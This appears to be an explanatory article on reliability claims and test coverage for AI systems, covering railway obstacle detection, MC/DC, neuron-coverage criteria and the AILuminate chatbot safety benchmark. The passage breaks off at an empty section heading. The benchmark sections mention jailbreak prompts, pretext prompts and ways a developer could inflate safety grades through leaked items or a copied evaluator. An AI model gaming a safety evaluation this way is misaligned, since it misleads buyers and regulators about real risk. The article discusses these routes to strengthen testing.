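# Test suites and coverage criteria for reliability claims about AI systems

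## Reliability, failure and testing: the terms needed

Reliability testing estimates how often a system will fail in use and how far that estimate can be trusted. This is harder when the system has a learned component, a part such as a neural network whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from a programmer. People who build, buy or approve such systems want a reliability claim, a statement that a given version of the system fails at no more than a stated rate, under stated conditions, with stated confidence.

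Driverless trains are a convenient example. They have run for decades on closed lines, such as metros with screen doors along the platform. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) notes that engineers can neglect unexpected obstacles on such lines. On an open line, a tree can fall or a child can walk onto the track, so the railway needs a system to detect obstacles. Suppose that a camera at the front of the train feeds a neural network, which sorts every image into "obstacle" or "no obstacle". Real designs have more parts. The German research project safe.trAIn, the case study in *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), aims at a full safety case (a documented argument that a system is safe enough) for a driverless regional train. One of its several learned components only marks which pixels of an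 image belong to the track.

A reliability claim about the simple classifier might be that version 3 misses at most one obstacle in 10,000, in daylight, on regional lines, at up to 100 km/h, with 95% confidence. "95% confidence" means that the procedure behind the claim would accept a worse classifier at most 5% of the time. Most of the other words also need defining, starting with "misses".

### What counts as a failure

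*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the standard terms. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. Reliability is continuity of correct service. For a system that handles separate requests or images, its usual measure is the probability of failure per demand, the chance that the system fails on one randomly drawn use.

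For obstacle detection, Gleirscher and colleagues define the hazard as the module signalling "no obstacle" when an obstacle is present. (The opposite mistake stops a train unnecessarily, which delays it but seldom does more harm.) This definition still needs a detection distance, since nobody expects a camera to find a person two kilometres away. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) collects researchers' measurements of human drivers. In German field experiments, drivers detected a person at a median distance of 240 m by day and less than 60 m by night, with or without a safety jacket. A classifier that misses a person at 500 m in the dark has not failed by any standard that human drivers meet. The specification has to state the required distance, and that distance may be wrong. Avižienis and colleagues cover this case by also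 counting it as a failure when a service meets its specification but the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

A component's failure rate also cannot be taken as the failure rate of the system that uses it. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) separates the component, meaning the trained model and the data pipeline that feeds it, from the larger software system that relies on it. Gleirscher and colleagues propose a design for trains with two independent detection channels and a voter that reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does. If one channel misses a fallen tree but the other detects it, the train still brakes, so the first channel's error does not become a system failure.

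Failures also differ in how much harm they do. Risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability. Avižienis and colleagues include both in their definition of dependability, which is the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable.

### What a test consists of

A test case pairs an input with a way of judging the output. A test suite is a set of test cases, or a rule for drawing them, along with the procedure for running and scoring them. Whatever does the judging is the test oracle: a label, a rule, a human or another model. (Some writers, among them those of *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022), use the word for the expected output itself.)

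The "stated conditions" of a reliability claim consist of an operational design domain and an operational profile. The operational design domain (ODD) is the range of conditions in which a system is designed to work. For the train, it would cover types of line, weather, light, signals, and anything that may appear in the clearance gauge, the space around the rails that has to stay free. The operational profile is how often each kind of input occurs in real use. Snow at night may belong to the ODD of both a line in Saxony and a line in Sicily, but it will be much more frequent in the Saxon line's profile.

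### Coverage in ordinary software

Testers can almost never try every input. For programs written by hand they therefore measure how much of the program their tests have exercised. A coverage criterion is a rule that sets out what a suite must exercise, and structural coverage is the kind that concerns a system's internals. A five-line program that acts on the classifier's output will do to show how it works:

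```
1  brake = False
2  if obstacle or red_signal:
3      brake = True
4  send_to_brakes(brake)
5  write_to_log(brake)
```

Statement coverage requires every line to run at least once. One test, with an obstacle on the track and the signal at red, achieves that. But if the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or" in line 2, the train would run into any obstacle behind a green signal, and the test would still pass with 100% coverage. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), written for NASA, makes the same point with a similar fragment of code and treats statement coverage as a bare minimum.

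Branch coverage, also called decision coverage, requires the decision in line 2 to be true at least once and false at least once. Two tests are enough, one with an obstacle on the track and one with a clear track, both with a green signal. Because the signal is never red, a program that ignored signals would pass both tests.

Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, fills this gap by requiring tests that show each condition can change the outcome by itself. In the first test, the track is clear and the signal is green, and the train does not brake. The second test adds only an obstacle, and the train brakes. The third has a clear track again but a red signal, and the train brakes. These three tests catch both of the mistakes above, but a line 2 that made the train brake for either danger alone but not for both together would still pass all three.

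Only the full set of combinations rules that out, and a decision with n inputs has 2ⁿ of them. MC/DC generally needs a minimum of n + 1 tests. For 36 inputs, that minimum is 37 tests, while the full set needs about 69 billion and would take almost 22 years at a hundred tests a second. Hayhurst and colleagues cite airborne software with decisions of more than 36 conditions, so the saving matters in practice. The American guidance they explain required MC/DC for airborne software at level A, the highest level.

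They also insist that coverage is a measure, not a way of testing. Testers write the tests from the requirements, then check which code the tests did not exercise. This order matters because structural coverage cannot reveal a requirement that nobody implemented. If line 2 omitted "or red_signal", two tests would give full MC/DC of what remains, and only someone who knew that trains must stop at red signals would notice the omission.

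### Why this does not carry over to a neural network

The code that runs a neural network is short and consists mostly of multiplications and additions. It executes the same lines for an empty track as for a track with a child on it. Only the numbers passing through it differ, and these depend on the weights, the often millions of parameters adjusted in training. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured line coverage on 15 networks for tasks that ranged from reading digits to steering a car and detecting malware. Ten randomly picked inputs executed every line of code in every network, and for most of the networks a single input did. A criterion that any input satisfies cannot separate good test suites from bad ones. MC/DC does not help either, because the code lacks written decisions with named conditions whose effects a tester could isolate. *DeepXplore* proposed counting active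 neurons instead of lines, an approach that has its own literature and problems.

A neural network also lacks a detailed specification to test against. Hayhurst and colleagues say software requirements should form a finite list of behaviours, each of which a tester can verify. "Detect obstacles" is a requirement of a sort, but no document defines which arrangements of pixels show a fallen tree. Developers train a network because they cannot write that document. They have labelled examples instead, but these do not determine the correct answer for a new image.

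*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) defines the test oracle problem as the challenge of telling correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. Where no automatic oracle exists, a human has to judge the output. Elaine Weyuker wrote about "non-testable" programs in 1982, before machine learning components made the problem normal. The braking program's oracle is a table with four rows, but for the classifier someone must look at every test image. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) names the cost and labour of obtaining such labels as a main obstacle to testing. Sometimes looking at the input is not enough, and Pei and colleagues point out that even a security professional has trouble telling whether a file is malicious without running it.

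*Software Testing for Machine Learning* attributes part of the problem to randomness, since a learned system can give different outputs for the same input. This matters little for the railway classifier. ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026), which an international board uses to examine software testers, distinguishes locked systems, whose weights stay fixed after deployment, from adaptive ones, which keep learning. A locked classifier nearly always gives the same output for the same image, apart from small effects of rounding and hardware. The larger problem is that nobody has an easy way to tell whether that output is right.

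Testers have found partial substitutes. One is to run several independently built systems on the same input and examine the cases where they disagree. Pei and colleagues did this with driving networks and found thousands of discrepancies. In one, a network steered left correctly on an image but steered right, into the guard rail, on a slightly darker version. The method is good at finding failures but poor at counting them, because separately built systems can make the same mistake and so not disagree. Simulation is another substitute. In the experiments that Tagiew and Balaji describe, 43 qualified train drivers sounded the horn whenever they saw a coloured cube on a simulated track, which yielded 711 measurements. Because the experimenters had placed the cubes, nobody had to label anything. But the test was less realistic, since the drivers were reacting to cubes rather than people and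 obstacles appeared far more often than on a real line.

When a test with a sound oracle exposes a failure in the braking program, the programmer can trace it to a line of code and correct that line. When a neural network fails a test, developers can retrain it, and this helps. When Pei and colleagues added 100 failure-provoking images to the 60,000 on which they had trained three digit-recognition networks, accuracy improved by one to three per cent more than it did with the same number of images chosen in other ways. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, therefore goes a little too far in arguing that bug fixing is impossible for a neural network because nobody knows what the individual parameters mean and so nobody can locate the error. But retraining changes the behaviour of the whole network and may not correct the failure that prompted it. ISTQB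 accordingly advises testers to treat an updated locked system as a new one and test it again.

Wiesbrock also argues that one wrong answer does not show a learned component to be unfit. Counterexamples probably always exist, and a classifier that errs once in 10,000 cases may be good enough. How much a single failure proves depends on the claimed error rate. One error among 1,000 random images is unsurprising if the claimed rate is one in 10,000. The same error is strong evidence against a claimed rate of one in ten million, because a classifier that good would err in only about one of every 10,000 such samples.

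In 2001 Hayhurst and colleagues wrote that the statistical methods that work well for physical devices do not apply to software, and they gave this as one reason the industry relied on structural coverage. Wiesbrock takes almost the opposite view of learned components, holding that only statistics can settle whether they are good enough. The examples above support Wiesbrock on how to make that final judgement, though coverage is still useful for finding what the sample has missed.

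### Three questions

Testing a learned component has to answer three questions, and a good answer to one of them does not supply the others.

Completeness means that the tests have covered everything relevant. A suite without night images provides no evidence about performance at night, however large it is. Testers can look for gaps inside the network or in the list of conditions that make up the operational design domain (ODD).

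A test set is representative if its cases occur in the same proportions as in real use. Wiesbrock shows that this is separate from coverage, using the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Both have covered both animals and run the tests correctly. In Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats at about three to four, a customer would experience an accuracy of 90.7%. A representative test set can also fail to cover rare cases. If rockfalls in snow make up one image in 100,000, a representative sample of 1,000 images has only a 1% chance of containing any.

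Testing alone cannot show whether the resulting failure rate is low enough for this use, because that depends on what a failure would do. For a freight train, Gleirscher and colleagues adopt a tolerable rate of one undetected obstacle in ten million hours, or about 1,140 years of continuous running, because a freight train collision would endanger fewer people than a passenger train collision. They judge that a single learned channel cannot reach that rate, so they use several. Tagiew and Balaji instead use the driver whom the system would replace as their benchmark. They cite an analysis of accident records from one European region, which estimated that drivers can avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) and about 12% over all conditions. The two standards are far apart, but European railway law accepts either an explicit estimate of the risk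 or a comparison with a similar system already proven in use. Tagiew and Balaji argue that a human driver can serve as that system.

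## What makes a test suite a standard

"Standard" has three meanings in testing. A process standard sets out how to plan, run and document tests. A shared suite fixes which tests everyone runs and how to score them. A pass mark is the result that counts as good enough. A supplier who advertises an obstacle detector as "tested to an international standard" may have followed only a process standard.

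The tolerable failure rate that Gleirscher and colleagues adopt for freight trains is a pass mark, but it does not specify which images to test on. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme that provides a shared test suite but sets no pass mark. It runs volunteers' models on data kept hidden from the volunteers, applies the same metrics to every model, and publishes the scores with their uncertainty (NIST, 2026).

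Process standards can leave out both the test suite and the pass mark. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. MLCommons (2026), an industry association that runs AI benchmarks, notes that the standard sets requirements for procedures and governance but has no metrics for showing that a model stays within acceptable risk. A supplier could document every procedure and still sell a classifier that misses one obstacle in ten.

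A field can have many published test suites without having a shared one. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed et al., 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which evaluators had used only 12 on leading language models by March 2024. Two developers could both report good safety results without running any of the same tests.

### Standards for the testing process

ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), is the international process standard for testing AI systems. This technical specification applies ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, a general series on software testing, to AI systems.

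The specification starts with risk, so testers identify what could go wrong with a system and then choose tests to match. For the train, the risk of missing a person at dusk would call for different tests from the risk of a software update slowing the braking signal. The specification then covers test levels (a component alone, components together, the whole system) and test types. According to the contents list that ISO/IEC published with the final draft, the test types include those common to all software and specialist ones for data quality and the trained model. Test design techniques and coverage measures come last, and the coverage measures are also divided into common and specialist ones.

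An earlier document, ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering — Software testing* (2020), or TR 29119-11, gave coverage more prominence. It has a chapter on testing the internals of neural networks, with six coverage measures (neuron, threshold, sign change, value change, sign-sign and layer). Each measures differently how much of the network's internal activity the tests have exercised. The 2020 document is a technical report, so it informs testers without binding them. The 2025 specification contains requirements, and anyone who claims to follow it must also follow two parts of the general series, on test processes and on documentation.

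It is better to put risk first and coverage last, as Hayhurst and colleagues advise for aircraft software. But an overview for every kind of AI system cannot provide the images for a railway test or the tolerable failure rate for a medical one.

In January 2026, *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series*, by the testing and certification company SGS, listed part 3 of the series as a draft and parts 7 and 8 as under development. Part 3 covers verification and validation, including formal methods and simulation. Part 7 covers red teaming (structured attempts to make a system misbehave), and part 8 covers assessing systems, such as chatbots, that answer text prompts with text.

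NIST is writing voluntary guidance on a narrower subject, automated benchmarks, in which software gives a language model a set of questions or tasks and scores the results. It released a first public draft, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft groups its practices under three tasks: defining the objective and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from a network of national AI institutes, covers only how to run evaluations, not how to build them or interpret the results.

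Some process guidance even leads organisations away from shared suites. In August 2026 NIST published another draft, AI 200-2, with a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations. ANSI (2026), the American standards institute, describes it as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. A hospital that builds its own test can fit it to its patients, but it can't then compare its result with that of a hospital that built a different test.

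### What a shared suite has to fix

A railway regulator that wants to compare obstacle detectors from several suppliers must publish more than a folder of images, because suppliers could use the images in different ways and get results that nobody can compare.

The regulator first has to define the population of cases, such as all the images that a front camera would record in daylight on German regional lines in one year. Without a defined population, a score applies only to the tested images. Tests of jailbreaks, prompts that get round a chatbot's safeguards, have had this problem. MLCommons (2026) describes how evaluators relied on informal collections of attacks, so each organisation tested a different set and could hardly justify its coverage claims to an auditor. MLCommons responded with a taxonomy that assigns every attack to exactly one category based on how it works.

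A selection rule then determines which cases from the population go into the suite. If suppliers choose their own images, they can leave out those taken in fog. Honest engineers may also leave them out without noticing, because clear images are easier to label.

The test oracle needs a known error rate. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues used a language model to judge how ten other models behave towards their users, and had experts review a sample. The majority of experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the reviewed cases. Readers can therefore allow for disagreement in about one case in six. If a suite does not report such a figure, readers cannot tell the system's mistakes from the judge's.

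A fixed test environment matters for similar reasons. If one supplier tested at full camera resolution and another on compressed images, the regulator would attribute the resulting difference in scores to the classifiers. For language models, the environment includes the wording around each question and the rule for extracting an answer from the reply. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the published method of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, specifies both.

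One run per image is normally enough for a locked classifier. Chatbots can give different answers to the same prompt, so the suite has to specify the number of repetitions. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to some prompt one time in five, a single run has a 20% chance of catching it, while ten runs have an 89% chance. If the suite doesn't specify the number, a supplier can also run it several times and report the best result.

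The regulator must also choose a statistic and report its uncertainty. On 1,000 images, scores of 98.2% and 98.0% differ by two images. The choice of statistic can also change how systems rank, as in ImpactBench, where rankings shifted with the weights given to different measures. In a report for NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend explicit statistical models, which can estimate how hard each question is and how much each source of variation contributes to a score. They tried the approach on 22 language models and three common benchmarks, and NIST says that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

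Version control applies to the test suite as well as to the system. Artificial Analysis now uses version 4.0 of a coding test called Terminal-Bench and lists version 2.1 as retired. Someone who compared an earlier score on version 2.1 with a later one on version 4.0 could mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

The regulator also needs a rule for which test images stay secret and when to replace them, because a supplier that has the images can train on them. It needs another rule requiring an independent tester, because a supplier that tests its own detector can choose a favourable configuration, or stop testing once it likes the result, without breaking any of the other rules.

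### AILuminate as an example

MLCommons' AILuminate, a safety test for chatbots, meets more of these conditions than most suites. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons, defamation, privacy, and unqualified medical, legal or financial advice. Each test case is a single prompt meant to draw out a harmful answer. Some prompts represent a "naive" user who asks outright, and others a "knowledgeable" user who adds a pretext, such as claiming to be an AI safety researcher.

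Three suppliers wrote the prompts. From these prompts, MLCommons randomly drew a practice set and an official set of 12,000 each, with 1,000 prompts per hazard in each set. Developers can request the practice set, a tenth of which is public. The official set is secret, and MLCommons keeps more prompts in reserve to rotate into it.

The oracle is a group of language models that judge each answer together. To train some of them, MLCommons had three people label each sampled answer and used the majority label. MLCommons also keeps the exact models secret, because a developer who had them could use them to filter a chatbot's answers, and the chatbot would then get a perfect score even if it weren't perfectly safe.

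The score is the percentage of answers that violate the guidelines. Every grade except the top one depends on how this score compares with a reference score. To set the reference score, the benchmark takes the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their two scores.

| Grade | Violating answers | Example, if the reference scores 2% |
|---|---|---|
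| Excellent | at most 0.1% | at most 0.1% |
| Very Good | at most half the reference score | up to 1% |
| Good | between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference score | between 1% and 3% |
| Fair | from 1.5 to under 3 times the reference score | from 3% to under 6% |
| Poor | at least 3 times the reference score | 6% or more |

The pass mark on this scale moves with the reference score. If small open models improve and the reference score falls from 2% to 1%, a chatbot that stays at 2.5% drops from Good to Fair. At least two small open models always get Good or better, however unsafe such models are at the time. The grades from Poor to Very Good therefore compare a chatbot with its current competitors, which helps a buyer choose between products but does not bound a failure rate.

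Only Excellent has an absolute threshold, and the evaluator's errors make it hard to reach. Ghosh and colleagues tuned the evaluator to miss as few violations as possible, which results in many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged two safe answers in a thousand, a flawless chatbot would miss the top grade. For the other grades, they note that the same bias affects the reference system's results, which reduces its effect. They still warn that the error band around a result can span more than one grade.

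The population is also limited, because neither kind of user is an expert attacker and every conversation consists of one prompt and one answer. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models received "Good" or "Very Good" in the ordinary test, but safety fell for every model tested when the prompts included jailbreaks. MLCommons' official results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, says that the tests "only have negative predictive power", meaning that a bad result reveals a weakness but a good one does not prove safety.

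MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who quotes a grade to name the system, the language and the version of the benchmark, and to compare the grade only with others from the same version and language. The guidelines also prohibit publishing results from the practice sets.

AILuminate is less strict about independence. MLCommons runs the official test itself, and insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reports that no tested model gets advance access to the official prompts or the evaluator. But MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations that have taken part in the working group behind the benchmark, and Google's Gemma is among the systems with published grades. Developers can also opt out, so a buyer cannot tell whether a missing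 grade would have been a bad one. The results page lists systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA whose providers prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results.

Version 1.1 of the safety test added French in February 2025, but MLCommons still presented the test as version 1.0 in mid-2026, alongside a draft jailbreak test (version 0.5). The organization has also announced a simple risk label for buyers and a service that gives developers private benchmarks to use before release.

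### Why the Common Criteria method does not transfer

Security evaluation has long combined a process, shared tests and a pass mark. Common Criteria is the main international framework for evaluating the security of IT products such as routers and firewalls, and more than thirty countries have agreed to recognise its certificates. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, explains how the framework works and where it fails, drawing partly on experience performing these evaluations between 2019 and 2021.

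For each category of product, experts write a list of security requirements and prescribe a test for each. The vendor writes down exactly what its product does. An accredited laboratory then sets up the product following the vendor's instructions, runs every prescribed test and records the evidence. A national body reviews the laboratory's work. In the American version of the scheme, a product has to match the list for its category, requirement by requirement.

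Suppose a vendor claims its router supports twelve cipher suites, combinations of algorithms for encrypting a connection. The evaluator offers the router one suite at a time and records which it accepts. If it accepts only nine, the claim is false. The evaluator does not have to estimate anything and knows the testing is finished after the twelfth suite.

The method has gaps even in these favourable conditions. Each test checks one requirement, so the tests can miss a fault that appears only when two functions interact. The functions that are hardest to test also get the least testing. A laboratory can easily connect to a router, for example, but may struggle to make the router start a connection, and the certificate does not show which functions were tested less thoroughly. The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory. Researchers have found critical vulnerabilities in products certified at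 high levels, and someone defeated one certified PIN-entry device with a small hole in its case and a paperclip. Patel does not estimate how often such failures occur.

The method has no starting point when a component is learned. Patel argues that the component's behaviour is a learned function rather than a list, that its version changes whenever its weights do, and that people discover its characteristic failures instead of specifying them in advance. It is unclear what a security requirement for a classifier should assert.

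This is right about behaviour, but testers can still list conditions. An entry for the train might be "a person on the track, in rain, at 200 metres". That entry covers countless images, and the classifier will detect the person in some and miss the person in others. A single test shows whether the router accepts a cipher suite, but each entry for the classifier needs a sample of images, and the result is a failure rate with some uncertainty. The list may also be incomplete. Few people would have thought to add a separate entry for the slightly darker image that Pei and colleagues' driving network got wrong.

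### Training on the test

Developers may train their systems on any fixed test suite, whether or not they intend to cheat. Language models learn from huge collections of text, which can include copies of test questions once those questions are public. This is called contamination. If a system fails on a share p of new items, a share c of the suite has leaked, and the system has learned to handle every leaked item correctly, its measured failure rate is p(1 − c). For example, if a chatbot were exactly as safe as AILuminate's reference system and half of the official prompts leaked into its training data, its measured failure rate could halve and its grade rise from Good to Very Good, with no improvement on any other prompt.

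Keeping the items secret prevents this, but developers can still learn from their scores. Suppose a developer submits twenty versions of a classifier to a secret test of 1,000 images. All twenty have a true failure rate of 2%, and they fail independently. By chance alone, the best of them will show a failure rate of about 1.2%, and the developer will advertise that one. A secret suite therefore needs a limit on the number of attempts, or a fresh set of images for the final result.

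AILuminate is partly open to this kind of tuning. One of its practice tests uses the same private evaluator as the official test, so a developer can adjust a chatbot to that evaluator without seeing an official prompt. Suppliers could also write several prompts as variations on one idea. MLCommons drew the practice and official prompts at random from the same pool, so the official set may well contain variants of practice prompts.

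Optimising for a test can be beneficial. MLCommons compares its work with crash-test ratings for cars, and says that the share of vehicles with five stars in one large market rose from almost nothing to more than 86% over several decades. Manufacturers surely designed their cars with the test in mind, but a stronger frame also helps in many crashes that the test does not include. A language model, however, can learn the right response to a particular prompt and still fail on a similar one, so the analogy holds only if the developer cannot know the test items in advance.

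The best reply to the objection is to standardise the procedure for choosing the test items and let the items change. The railway regulator could publish a rule that each year it will pick journeys at random from the timetable, record them with a specified camera, and have two people label every image. Suppliers would know everything about the test except the images, which the regulator could release for training after each round. NIST's programme similarly uses datasets that their providers have kept out of public circulation, though NIST does not promise to replace them on a schedule.

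Changing the items makes scores from different years slightly harder to compare, because each sample differs by chance, but this matters little for a large suite. With 12,000 prompts, a score of 2% has a margin of error of about 0.25 percentage points at 95% confidence, if the prompts are independent. Fresh items also reveal contamination. A chatbot that scores 1% on the old prompts and 2% on new ones from the same pool has almost certainly learned the old ones. The same gap could be chance within a single hazard category, where each set has only 1,000 prompts.

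The procedure takes a lot of work, since the oracle must judge every new image or answer. It also needs a source of new cases. A railway can use its timetable, but nobody has a list of everything that people might type into a chatbot, and Ghosh and colleagues say that privacy makes it almost impossible to use real conversations of this kind. MLCommons hired people to imagine harmful requests and write both the official and reserve prompts for AILuminate. If users start asking for something that none of those people thought of, a fresh draw from the reserve will miss it too.

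## Coverage measured inside a neural network

Test writers can include only the situations they think of. Structural coverage seems to avoid this limit because it is measured on a system's internals and needs neither a list of situations nor labels. Guo and colleagues surveyed 89 papers that apply the idea to neural networks, the earliest from 2017. The papers use coverage to judge whether a test suite is thorough enough and to guide the creation and selection of tests. The second use depends on the assumption that exploring more of a network's behaviour uncovers more errors. The survey lists the link between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

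### Counting active neurons

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. The most popular function, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves the others alone. Pei and colleagues count a neuron as active when its output exceeds a threshold that the tester chooses, and define neuron coverage as

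neuron coverage = (neurons active on at least one test) ÷ (all neurons)

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, use a tiny network to illustrate their own criteria, and its first hidden layer is small enough to work through by hand. It takes two numbers, a and b, and has three neurons:

- Neuron 1 outputs ReLU(4a + b).
- Neuron 2 outputs ReLU(−2b).
- Neuron 3 outputs ReLU(b − a).

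The input (0, 1) gives outputs of 1, 0 and 1. With a threshold of zero, it activates two of the three neurons, for a coverage of 67%. The input (0, −1) gives 0, 2 and 0, which activates the remaining neuron. Together the two inputs reach 100% neuron coverage, even though infinitely many other possible inputs remain untested.

Larger networks can be almost as easy to cover. Sun and colleagues remark that a few inputs from the training data can be enough for 100% coverage. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) measured coverage on networks that recognize handwritten digits. At a threshold of zero, 800 images of a single digit gave 100% neuron coverage of one network, as did 800 images of all ten digits. If the railway classifier behaved like this, photographs of empty track would be enough for 100% neuron coverage.

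A higher threshold makes the criterion harder to satisfy, but the result then depends heavily on the threshold, and nothing about the network or its task determines which threshold is right. Usman and colleagues found that the standard test set of 10,000 digits gave one small network 100% coverage at a threshold of zero and 24% at 0.75. For a larger network that classifies photographs, coverage was 99% at 0.5 and 14% at 0.75.

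Neuron coverage also does not measure which neurons are active together. Pei and colleagues motivate neuron coverage with the example of a network that tells faces from cars and has one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. The network might mistake a clown for a car because both neurons are active at once, and random tests would rarely include a clown. But a tester can cover both neurons without a clown, by using an ordinary face to activate the first and a red car to activate the second.

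Requiring tests to cover every combination of active and inactive neurons would close this gap, but the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to test. Three neurons have 8 combinations, and 100 neurons have about 10³⁰. Some combinations also cannot occur. In the small network above, neurons 2 and 3 are both active only if a and b are negative, and then neuron 1 is inactive, so no input activates all three.

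### Dividing up each neuron's range

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed finer criteria. The tester first runs the training data through the network and records the lowest and highest output of each neuron. For k-multisection coverage, the tester then divides each neuron's range into k equal sections and counts how many of them the tests reach:

k-multisection coverage = (sections reached, summed over all neurons) ÷ (k × number of neurons)

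Suppose the training inputs for the three-neuron example filled the square where a and b are between −1 and 1. The output of neuron 1 then ranged from 0 to 5, and the outputs of the other two neurons ranged from 0 to 2. With k = 3, each neuron has a low, a middle and a high section, for nine sections in all.

| Input (a, b) | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron coverage so far | 3-section coverage so far |
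|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1, low | 0, low | 1, middle | 2/3 | 3/9 |
| (0, −1) | 0, low | 2, high | 0, low | 3/3 | 5/9 |
| (1, 0) | 4, high | 0, low | 0, low | 3/3 | 6/9 |

The third input doesn't raise neuron coverage, but it covers a new section, which raises multisection coverage. In Usman and colleagues' experiments, multisection coverage also kept rising gradually as they added tests, while neuron coverage of one digit-recognition network reached its maximum after a tenth of the test set.

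A single input that keeps every neuron within its training range covers exactly one of each neuron's k sections, so it scores 1/k whether it is an ordinary image or a very odd one. *DeepGini* (2019) points out that almost all single tests therefore have the same multisection coverage, so a tester cannot use the criterion to choose which image to label first. The criterion is informative only for sets of images, and full coverage needs at least k images.

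Ma and colleagues call the range seen in training a neuron's "major function region" and everything outside it the corner-case region. Two of their criteria count visits to the corner cases:

neuron boundary coverage = (upper and lower limits exceeded) ÷ (2 × number of neurons)

strong neuron activation coverage = (upper limits exceeded) ÷ (number of neurons)

The input (1.5, 0.5) makes neuron 1 output 6.5, above its training maximum of 5, and leaves the other two at zero. It scores 1/3 for strong activation and 1/6 for boundary coverage. Boundary coverage cannot exceed 50% in this network because ReLU outputs cannot fall below zero and all three neurons reached zero in training.

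Usman and colleagues measured boundary coverage of only 0.6% to 5.6% on the standard test sets for five networks, because the test images closely resembled the training images. A tester could raise the figure with stranger images, but such images are not always relevant. For example, random static might push many neurons past their limits, but a train camera does not need to classify static correctly.

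Top-k coverage is the share of neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer on at least one test. Like the other criteria above, it treats neurons one at a time.

### Borrowing from MC/DC

Sun and colleagues wanted to test how neurons affect each other, and took MC/DC as their model. They treat each neuron in one layer as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Their main criterion, sign-sign coverage, looks at each neuron's total before ReLU and asks whether it is negative. (Zero counts as positive.) Two tests cover a pair of neurons, i in one layer and j in the next, if

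- the sign of i differs between the two tests,
- every other neuron in i's layer keeps its sign, and
- the sign of j differs.

Coverage is the share of all such pairs that the suite covers. Three variants replace one or both of the sign changes with a large change in value, and the tester decides how large.

In one of Sun and colleagues' worked examples, the two tests are (0.1, 0) and (0, −1). The totals in the first hidden layer are 0.4, 0 and −0.1 for the first test, and −1, 2 and −1 for the second. Only neuron 1 changes sign. The first neuron of the next layer computes 2 × (neuron 1) − 7 × (neuron 2) + 1 × (neuron 3) from the outputs after ReLU. Its total goes from 0.8 to −14, so it changes sign too, and the two tests cover this pair of neurons.

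But that change came from neuron 2, whose output rose from 0 to 2 without changing sign. Neuron 1's output fell from 0.4 to 0, which alone would have lowered the total from 0.8 to 0, and zero still counts as positive. A neuron can alter the result while staying positive, unlike a condition in the braking program, which cannot alter the decision while it stays true. Sign-sign coverage therefore has the form of MC/DC but does not isolate the effect of a single neuron.

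Sign-sign coverage is hard to satisfy. Sun and colleagues prove that any suite with 100% sign-sign coverage also has 100% neuron coverage. Usman and colleagues measured sign-sign coverage of 6% to 44% on the standard test sets. To get higher figures, Sun and colleagues generated tests for each pair of neurons. They reached 87% to 100% on ten small digit-recognition networks, and between 6% and 19% of the generated test pairs were adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but that the network classifies differently.

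They present these examples as evidence that the criterion is useful. However, their algorithm looked for the smallest change to an image that would satisfy the criterion, and searching for small changes that flip something inside a network is also a good way to find adversarial examples. The percentages do not separate the contribution of the criterion from that of the search.

### Surprise coverage and NLC

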